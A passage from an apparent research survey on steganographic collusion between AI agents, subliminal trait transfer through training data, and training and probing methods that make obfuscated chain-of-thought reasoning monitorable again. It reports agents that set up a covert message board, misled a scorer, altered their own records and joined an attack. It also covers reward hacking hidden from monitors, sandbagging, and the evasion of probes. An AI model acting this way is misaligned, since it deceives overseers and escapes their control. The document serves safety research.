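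Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had created or trained into models. In one test, they reused the coin task with models that had learned replacement words for "heads" and "tails". The normalised gap was about zero when the receiver and the sentinel were the same model, and 0.92 when the sentinel had not learned the replacements. Giving a sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap, because the sentinel worked out what the words meant more often.

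The measure also distinguishes private codes from hints that anyone can read. In another test, the right decision on a loan application depended on the applicant's nationality, and a model learned to write summaries that conveyed the decision without stating the nationality. An untrained model could predict the decision from these summaries as accurately as the trained model could, so there was no positive gap. The summaries were still misleading to anyone looking for an explicit mention of nationality, but they contained no code that only the trained model could use.

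To use the measure, an overseer must be able to give the same text to both models and observe their responses safely. The overseer also needs a task with known answers that the hidden information would help with, which is a serious limitation if nobody knows what the message is about. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer the original question, but rose sharply when the task was to find remarks about being tested.

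The gap also depends on the choice of sentinel. If the receiver understands advanced mathematics and the sentinel doesn't, even an openly written proof can produce a positive gap. A gap that persists across several sentinels, including highly capable ones, is better evidence of a code. A low score doesn't rule out a hidden message, because the receiver could hide its advantage by sandbagging or wait until after the test to act on the information.

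Overseers can also look for collusion in the agents' activations, but they can easily mistake other signals for collusion. According to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), published detectors could not tell colluding agents from agents that had received the same instruction to collude and refused. The best detector in the study ranked colluders above refusers every time, but mostly by detecting the instruction. Without that clue, it ranked them correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

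### The message board at OpenAI

The clearest documented case of unsanctioned communication outside collusion experiments is the Hugging Face incident of 2026. It took place in OpenAI's training and testing systems, which were not set up to study communication.

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in a shared store of software packages asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test started a new message board in the same kind of store, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these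 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents wrote most of their messages in abbreviated but readable English, so they didn't need a secret convention. An OpenAI team observed some of this activity in May, and in June staff linked a security alert to an improvised message board but decided the test could continue. The leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not realise how significant the communication was. The overseers failed to look closely enough or act on what they saw, which is a different problem from being unable to recognise a disguised message.

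In its chain of thought, one agent described the store as "a covert mailbox among agents". Many agents tried to mislead the automated scorer about their actions, and some altered parts of their own records in small tests. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed little interest in manipulating their reasoning and rarely wrote about avoiding detection by humans.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, but this alone doesn't explain why they cooperated. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, and they were looking for ways to fool the same scorer. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 showed an intention to help other agents or the group. Some agents did risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

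OpenAI thinks training with an official collaboration tool taught the model to cooperate in other settings too. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to exchange, became much more common. This is evidence that ordinary training can encourage unauthorised communication, although it doesn't show that training will teach models to disguise it.

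Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the enormous transcripts, although Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators found no specific lies in its analysis, but they could not rule out deception.

There appears to be no documented case, outside experiments, of models hiding messages to each other in innocent-looking text. Strange wording alone does not establish one. Anwar and colleagues reproduce an odd passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, but say it could be harmless or an attempt at encoding.

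### The chain of thought as the channel

There also seems to be no published experiment in which one model's chain of thought carried a hidden message to a different model. Several experiments, including most of Anwar and colleagues' tests, have treated the chain of thought as a message from a model to itself. Anwar and colleagues point out that the measure would work equally well with separate senders and receivers. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, the hidden information was in the messages between agents.

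Agents can also collude without revealing it in their reasoning or using that reasoning to communicate. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments on agents that make market decisions. Telling the agents that someone would monitor their behaviour or thoughts usually reduced collusion slightly. But when the prompt encouraged collusion only indirectly, telling them that their thoughts were monitored increased collusion considerably, while the model that assessed their reasoning found it no more collusive. The monitoring failed in this case, but the result is not evidence that the chain of thought contained a message.

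A hidden message in a chain of thought would matter most in systems that pass one model's reasoning to another. Mind & face, in which one model reasons and another writes the answer, would be a good setup for testing this. Researchers could train the two models together, then give the mind's reasoning to the trained face and to an equally capable model that had not trained with that mind. If the reasoning helped the face answer questions that the other model could not, researchers would have reason to suspect a private code. They would still have to check that the face had not just become better at understanding ordinary reasoning, for example by testing both the face and the other model on reasoning from an unrelated model.

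## Traits passed on through innocuous training data

Developers often train a new model (the "student") on text generated by an existing model (the "teacher"), including chains of thought. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire traits that are never mentioned in its training text, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

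### From numbers to a favourite animal

In the best-known experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer containing anything except numbers and separators, then trained a copy of the same model, without the instructions, on the remaining answers. When they asked this student model for its favourite animal, it showed the teacher's preference for owls.

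Training on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference. A teacher's preference can have a large effect on the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% with only 10,000 examples.

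Traits other than animal preferences can pass on in the same way. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a bias towards particular answer letters in multiple-choice questions. The bias passed on in seven of eight models, though the shift ranged from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated requests from a teacher that had learned to count letters. A control student stayed at the original model's score of 26.6%. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that a preference learned from numbers also affected pictures. An image generator that used the student to interpret its prompts drew the favoured animal more often.

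### When the teacher is misaligned

Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in code and in chains of thought. In the experiment closest to ordinary model development, students trained on filtered chains of thought from a misaligned teacher. Owen Hughes took the headline of his Live Science report on the study from an answer that advised murdering a man in his sleep.

Chains of thought are harder to filter than numbers. A worked solution can be careless or hostile in tone without containing an objectionable statement, and a student model might learn from that. Comparing that student with one trained by an aligned teacher shows how much the teacher matters, but not whether the trait passed on through meaning that the filter missed or through a signal no reader could have recognised. The number experiments are therefore better evidence of a hidden signal, though the chain-of-thought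 experiment is better evidence that the effect could matter in practice.

A later paper, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), found that students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned but did not reach their teachers' rates. Students picked up substantial misalignment even when the data came from an aligned source. An aligned teacher could also correct a misaligned student, even with data similar to what had made the student misaligned.

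### Why copying unrelated outputs can copy a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through one small training step, Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs on some unrelated inputs. The teacher's outputs on these inputs now differ from the student's by about J·Δ_T. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

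Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two steps is then

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖J · Δ_T‖²

This is a positive number times a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's step, whatever the unrelated inputs are. Since the teacher's step reduced the teacher's training loss, a small enough step by the student will also reduce that loss or leave it unchanged, to a first approximation.

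For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. Its liking for owls is a + b, and its output on a number task is 2a − b. In the teacher, both weights rise by 0.1, so its liking for owls becomes 0.2 and its number output becomes 0.1. The smallest weight change that lets the student match that number output is a = 0.04 and b = −0.02. This raises the student's liking for owls to 0.02, although nothing in its training measured that liking.

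If the student is instead a different model, in which the number output is b − 2a, the smallest change that matches the teacher is a = −0.04 and b = 0.02, and the student's liking for owls falls to −0.02. The guarantee doesn't hold unless the teacher and student share a starting point. Even if they do, the student may learn nothing. For example, if the number output were a − b in both models, the teacher's change would not affect it.

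Real training only roughly satisfies these assumptions. It takes many steps, and the student leaves the shared starting point after the first one. Students usually train on tokens sampled from the teacher instead of its full output probabilities. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from an instruction, so its weights had not changed.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning over many training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights but learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. After this training, it recognised 55% of digits, compared with about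 10% for guessing.

The student's training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition. Their alignment with that direction averaged 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, and it was positive in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this component from each step, the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits. A tiny bias can therefore have a large effect if it persists through training.

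The teacher's weights can also move too far from their starting point. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that students first learned more as the teacher's weights changed, then less once the change became too large for the approximation to hold. The choice of outputs also matters. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals and let students copy only its outputs on digits. Convolutional networks, a common design, inherited almost none of the confusion, while a small network of a simpler design confused the items about 41% as often as its teacher.

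### Information without a message

Subliminal learning by itself is not evidence that models communicate. It can pass information from one digit classifier to another, and in that sense there is a channel, but a digit classifier cannot intend to tell another anything. By contrast, the agents that learned to exchange secrets through security updates chose messages and acted on what they read.

A person could use the effect on purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects examples from existing data in which people preferred one answer to another, so nobody has to write a suspicious example. It keeps examples where an instruction such as "be sycophantic" would make a model favour the preferred answer more strongly. Training on the selected data made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random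 selection did. A misaligned model that controlled its successor's training data could in principle do the same, but that would be deliberate sabotage, which the owl experiment doesn't involve.

### Why reading the data is not enough

Filtering by meaning removes text about owls but cannot remove a preference that affects only how often the teacher model chooses certain numbers.

Suppose an ordinary model writes 087 an average of once per 1,000 numbers, while the teacher that loves owls writes it 1.5 times per 1,000. Nobody could detect the difference in a list of ten numbers. In 100,000 numbers, 087 would appear about 150 times instead of 100. That is a difference of five standard deviations, which training can respond to. An auditor who had the ordinary model's numbers for comparison could find the excess, but could not tell from it that the trait concerned owls.

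Researchers disagree about how such differences produce the trait. Cloud said in an early interview for IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, "We don't know exactly how it works." Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of an unrelated token such as "087". Schrodi and colleagues later found that students still learned the preference without the entangled tokens. They traced the signal to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.

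*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. This shift makes the model talk about cats and, as a side effect, changes the numbers it writes. A student model that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift, so it talks about cats too.

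Their experiments support this for both the teacher and the student. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed on. When they reversed the student's learned shift, more than half of its preference disappeared. The steering vectors could not make the model prefer four of the animals, including raccoons and frogs, and preferences for those animals did not pass on through the numbers either. The instruction has much the same effect as a small change to the model, which also explains why the owl experiment works even though the teacher's weights never changed.

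In some models, the frequency of each number carries much of the signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia, a family of small open models, 40 to 92% of the effect remained, but only 5 to 36% remained in OLMo, another family. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. A defence that rearranges the data may therefore work for only some models.

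Auditors can look for a trait without having to find it in the wording of any single example. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for an instruction that would make a model more likely to produce the data. It recovered descriptions of the trait from preference data selected to transmit one, but almost always returned something generic for randomly selected data. Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student model's trait from its weights.

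### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter and leave the model's original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. They concluded that it is an artefact of training with LoRA adapters. That conclusion now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, although their model had only 160 million parameters.

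The effect can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with a prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with this prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. They see this as a sign that the channel is unreliable, but a developer who tests a model with one prompt and deploys it with another could miss the trait.

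Early results suggested that traits pass from teacher to student through numbers only if the two share a base model. Tang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with animal preferences. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every control student's, and the median gain among those students. By chance, fewer than 5% of students in any row would normally exceed every control student.

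| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

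A shared model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a big difference. In the table, "initial weights" means the random weights before any training. The theorem's starting point is the finished model just before the teacher acquires its trait, so only the first row meets the theorem's condition. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

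*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model instructed to love cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families more readily through ordinary language. This case is more relevant to chains of thought, but ordinary language can also carry hints that a filter misses, so the mechanism may be different.

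A shared model seems to matter less in a method some developers use, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed on this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Filtering the text would miss the source of the trait, since the teacher didn't write any of it. But much of the signal was visible in the probabilities. When the researchers excluded animal names from the training calculation, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some still passed between copies of the same model.

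Measuring a teacher model's bias isn't enough to predict how much of it the teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents about a favourite animal. Teachers whose documents stated the preference at the start were about as biased as those whose documents stated it at the end, but they passed on much less of the bias.

### New models trained on old reasoning

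A model can inherit obfuscated reasoning without subliminal learning. If an older model cheats on tests without mentioning it, a student that imitates its transcripts can learn both to cheat and not to mention it. This is ordinary imitation, so the two models don't need to start from the same model.

Filtering can reduce the amount of cheating a student model trains on while increasing the share that is silent. Suppose a collection of transcripts contains 60 hacks planned openly in the reasoning and 40 silent ones, and a filter that reads the reasoning removes 90% of the first kind and 5% of the second. The student then trains on 6 open hacks and 38 silent ones, so the silent share rises from 40% to 86%. Anthropic's filtering of transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview could have had this effect, but the company has not published figures that would show whether it did.

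Some evidence suggests that student models inherit how a teacher reasons as well as what it concludes. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on the reasoning of a Qwen-based DeepSeek model. After training, the two models more often concentrated their attention on the same sentences when reading the same reasoning. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and it concerns useful reasoning, not concealment.

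According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI found that student models learned coding and defensive security better from exact chains of thought than from summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives this as a reason to keep the originals from outsiders. The advantage could come from the detail that summaries leave out, so it isn't evidence of a hidden signal.

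Reasoning in the training data can also make a student safer. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that had trained on bad answers together with an instruction requesting them. The instruction is supposed to keep the bad behaviour from becoming a general habit, but the behaviour can return when the model sees the same instruction again. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from answers by Qwen3-32B, and the researchers then measured misalignment with that instruction in the prompt:

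- 18.4% if Qwen had answered without reasoning;
- 6.3% if Qwen had reasoned first but the researchers had removed the reasoning;
- 3.1% if they had kept it.

Most of the improvement thus occurred even when the student never saw the reasoning, so the reasoning must have changed the answers themselves. The researchers suggest that written reasoning helps because it gives a reason for the bad answer, such as the user wanting an incorrect one. That reason was true here, but if an older model had given a false excuse for cheating, a student might learn to make the same excuse.

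The evidence that obfuscation itself can be passed on this way is indirect. Mitrani and colleagues showed that it can spread from one task to another within a model, and OpenAI found that training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Neither result shows that a student model inherits its teacher's tendency to conceal misbehaviour, and no published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

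In such an experiment, researchers could penalise one of two copies of a model for reasoning about cheating. Both copies would then write chains of thought for tasks that offer no way to cheat, and researchers would train a new copy of the original model, called a student, on each set. If the penalised copy's student later concealed more of its hacks than the other student did, the habit would have passed on through reasoning that contained no hacks to conceal. Repeating the experiment with students from another model family would show whether the transfer depended on a shared starting model.

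## Making obfuscated reasoning informative again

If a model's chain of thought has stopped revealing its misbehaviour, the developer can discard the model, go back to an earlier version or try to repair it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to repair models with extra training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. This training doesn't use a monitor or require anyone to label outputs as good or bad.

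### Measuring what the reasoning gives away

The reward is based on conditional mutual information. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output, and let H stand for uncertainty in bits. Then

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

This is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output when they have already seen the prompt.

Suppose a prompt is equally likely to lead to an honest program or to one that cheats, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning always shifts the odds to 90/10 in favour of one or the other, the remaining uncertainty is

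−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the reasoning supplies about 0.53 bits. If the model writes the same bland text before both programs, the reasoning supplies nothing. A model that always produced exactly the same output would also score zero, however open its reasoning, because there would be no uncertainty to remove.

### The training procedure

Nobody can list every program a model might write, so the researchers estimate this quantity from a group of attempts at the same prompt, typically 8 or 16. For each output o, they calculate how probable the model would have found it after its own chain of thought z, and after each of the other chains in the group. The reward is

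[log p(o | x, z) − log (average of p(o | x, z′) over every chain z′ in the group)] ÷ length of o

For example, suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three chains. The average probability is 0.275, so the reward is log₂(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.5 bits, divided by the length. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward would be zero.

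The researchers cap the reward at about the 75th percentile of each group of attempts. Making the most informative reasoning even more informative then earns no extra reward, so training concentrates on the less informative attempts.

They also limit how much training can change the output that follows a given chain of thought. Otherwise the model could earn reward by giving familiar words new meanings. They measure the change with chi-squared divergence, which divides each output's new probability by its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over the outputs using the old probabilities. If some reasoning used to lead to honest code 90% of the time and to a hack 10% of the time, and training reversed those odds, the divergence would be about 7.1. The experiments used limits between 0.2 and 1.

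The reward changes only how the model writes its reasoning, and the penalty for exceeding the limit changes only how it writes the output. This separation is similar to the one in reward targeting. Under these rules, a model can become easier to monitor either by continuing to cheat and saying so, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or by switching to honest work and describing that, which they call replacement. The reward doesn't favour either one.

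### Repairing three damaged models

The researchers first made the reasoning of several models less informative on purpose, so that they could measure how much the repair restored.

One kind of damage came from compression, which can remove reasoning steps that a monitor needs. The researchers rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for correct answers to science questions and penalised it for length. On the test questions, its median chain of thought shrank from 881 tokens to 261. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, the two qualities that Emmons and colleagues proposed, and the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair raised the rating to 3.66 and the median length to 384 tokens, recovering 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

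Most of this recovery may come from longer chains of thought. A copy of the model saved halfway through the compression had a median of 367 tokens and a rating of 3.62 without any repair. On a broad set of exam questions and on competition maths, it did about as well as the repaired model at a similar length. Stopping the compression early would therefore have had much the same effect. However, the worst of the four chains of thought for each science question had an average rating of 3.44 after the repair, compared with 3.34 for the halfway copy.

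The researchers also tried a harder case, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had trained it on short programming problems to pass two visible tests while fooling a monitor that read its reasoning. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set.

The remaining model had learned to obfuscate from documents. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels had found that models hide their reasoning after training on synthetic documents about a monitor that reads it. The share of cases in which GPT-OSS-120B deceived users undetected rose from 1.7% to 25.7%. Anwar and colleagues reproduced this with a customer-support agent for an invented company. Internal data described a product defect, and a customer asked whether a defect was known. The agent learned from the documents to deny such defects, and then that a monitor would look for signs of concealment and that the agent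 might be shut down. The documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning.

The table shows the results on problems the models had not trained on. "Honest success" means passing all the tests or admitting the defect.

| Task and stage | Hacked or denied the defect | Honest success | Misbehaviour caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
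| Programming, reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Programming, reward and limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Defects, before repair | 55.6% | 17.3% | 39.5% | 9.4% |
| Defects, reward without the limit | 0% | 100% | none to catch | 0% |
| Defects, reward and limit | 24.5% | 74.6% | 93.1% | 0.8% |

In the programming task, undetected hacks fell from 85% of attempts to about 17% with the full method. Most of that improvement came from the model cheating less. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of hacks, the drop in cheating alone would have cut undetected hacks to about 26% of attempts. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks, though some of these may have been honest programs with a bug that the visible tests didn't reveal. Without the limit, about two thirds of the programs failed even the visible tests, so hacking had largely stopped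 because the model was writing code that didn't work.

The researchers also checked whether the repair had changed what the reasoning meant. They gave the repaired model's chains of thought to the old, obfuscating model and had it write the code. The old model solved 47.6% of the problems this way, almost as many as the repaired model (48.2%) and far more than the 12% it solved with its own reasoning. So the repaired model had learned to write reasoning that the old model could already turn into correct code.

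In the defect task, undetected denials fell from about 34% of the cases with a defect to about 2%. Before the repair, the agent typically noted in its reasoning that no public advisory existed and concluded that it should say no. Afterwards, it usually stated that the internal data confirmed the defect and answered yes. Detection improved consistently between runs, but the denial rate varied widely. It averaged 14% after 500 training steps and 24.5% after 700, so longer training did not reliably make the agent more honest. The researchers failed to create the same damage in two other models, so this result comes only from GPT-OSS-120B.

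### Models without deliberate damage

The training also helped somewhat when nobody had degraded the reasoning first. Anwar and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested the model on three collections of harmful requests. A monitor read each chain of thought up to some sentence and predicted whether the response would be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses, so guessing scores 50%.

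| Collection | Unsafe responses | Monitor reading the text | Probe reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The monitor did better on SORRY-Bench even though the model gave about as many unsafe responses as before, so safer behaviour can't fully explain the improvement. After the training, the text was about as informative as the original model's activations had been.

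There is less evidence that the reasoning came to matter more for the answer. The researchers stopped models at successive points in their reasoning, had them finish many times from each point, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On ethical dilemmas with a hint in the prompt, the share of chains containing such a passage rose from 24% to 32%, but the chains had more than doubled in length, which gave them more chances to contain one. On science questions, the share rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, well within the margin of error.

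### What the reward leaves out

Reasoning can be informative about an output without revealing what a monitor wants to know. An earlier paper by the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), splits the information into two parts. If Y is the property a monitor looks for in the output, such as whether a program cheats, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

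Only the first part helps the monitor. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four programs: an honest one and a cheating one in Python, and an honest one and a cheating one in Java. Reasoning that reveals only the language gives 1 bit of information about the output but none about whether the program cheats. The researchers argue that if training only adds information about the output, it cannot make any property harder to monitor and must make some property easier to monitor. But they acknowledge that training may also remove information.

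Intent is an even harder problem, because Y has to be something one can determine from the prompt and output. A sandbagging model can reason its way to a wrong answer and then give it. That reasoning predicts the answer perfectly but looks like an honest mistake. Similarly, the coding agent's excuse that the tests look outdated is useful for predicting what it will do, but not for understanding why. The reward gives the model no incentive to state its motive instead.

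The easiest way to predict an output is to copy it into the reasoning. The group reports that this did not become a problem in its experiments, perhaps because models tend to reason step by step and have not settled on the whole output when they start. But in the defect task, all ten published chains of thought from the repaired model end by stating the final answer. They also discuss the evidence, so they aren't just copies, but stating the answer probably made the monitor's job easier. A copied output can still be useful if it lets a monitor stop an action before it happens. Yan and Hewitt found that monitors caught hacks more easily when the reasoning contained a draft of the output.

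Text that only the model can read could also earn a high reward, because the score is computed from the model's own probabilities. If a model wrote about cheating before every honest program and about honest work before every hack, its reasoning would supply a full bit of information. The researchers limited how much meanings could change to prevent this, and the swapped chains of thought are good evidence that the limit worked in the programming task. The defect task adds some reassurance, because a monitor from a different model family could still read the repaired reasoning. However, the limit compares the model with its state at the start of the repair, so it would preserve any private code the model already had.

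The training puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, but Bakker and Anwar (2026) say in their summary of the work that it avoids training against a monitor because it uses none. A model therefore gets no feedback about what a particular monitor overlooks. The framework in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* also suggests that this kind of pressure should be fairly safe, because a model can predict a hack well by openly describing it. OpenAI's 2025 penalty, by contrast, discouraged such descriptions.

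Training a model to write informative reasoning risks making it better at shaping that reasoning on request. Anwar and colleagues tested this by giving the compressed model instructions about how to reason. It followed a length-adjusted 6.1% of them before the repair and 6.0% or 7.0% afterwards, depending on how much change they allowed. The test is useful, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if it had an incentive to conceal something.

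They also did not test whether the repair lasts when a developer later trains the model for something else, or against a monitor. In one of the earlier paper's tasks, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a maths problem, and a model trained against a monitor learned to write genuine-looking reasoning before giving such an answer. Encouragingly, adding the information reward during that training reduced both the hacking and the deception. Nobody has yet tried the repair on a frontier model whose reasoning became less informative on its own, as Astra's did.

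### Reading activations instead

Another option is to leave the obfuscated text alone and look for the misbehaviour in the model's activations. A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for this. It takes the list of numbers h that represents the model's state at one token and calculates

score = w · h + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. If the score is high enough, the probe flags the case.

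*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced OpenAI's obfuscation result in open models, then tested probes on them. These models had learned to hack without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning, both in short Python problems and in a task called Largest Island, where only hacking earned the task reward.

Probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens still caught most of the hacks after the text no longer revealed them. This high recall doesn't show how many false alarms the probes raised. The study also found that hacking weakened the relationship between the activations during the reasoning and those during the answer, which is consistent with a model writing about one thing and doing another.

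A probe shows only that a pattern in the activations correlates with hacking, which is weaker than the title's claim that the model "still knows". In *A False Average* (2026), for example, a probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter monitor was given pairs of one disguised hack and one honest solution. It picked out the hack 94% of the time, while the monitor's own verdict did so only 57% of the time. With only the actions as input, the probe was right 78% of the time, so much of its advantage came from the disguised reasoning. It may have detected something about how that text was written, rather than the monitor's recognition of a hack that the innocent-looking reasoning then overrode.

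The probes in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* were tested on models that had been trained to fool a monitor that reads text. The reward didn't encourage those models to fool the probes, so the probes' high recall doesn't show that they would work on a model trained to evade them. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites work in which models learned to evade probes while continuing to misbehave, and in which the evasion also worked on probes that weren't used in training.

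*The Obfuscation Atlas*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, added deception probes to the reward in a coding task where models naturally learned to hard-code the expected answers. Some models learned to evade the probes, but others stayed honest as long as the penalty from the probe was large enough and a second penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

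The same study found that activations can drift during reinforcement learning until a probe no longer detects deception, even if the probe doesn't affect the reward. Keeping a probe out of training therefore isn't enough to keep it accurate. Developers would have to retrain it as the model changes, using fresh examples of hacks that somebody has already identified. Those examples need to come from the training run, because monitors trained on hacks that a model produced on request may miss the ones it learns through reinforcement learning.
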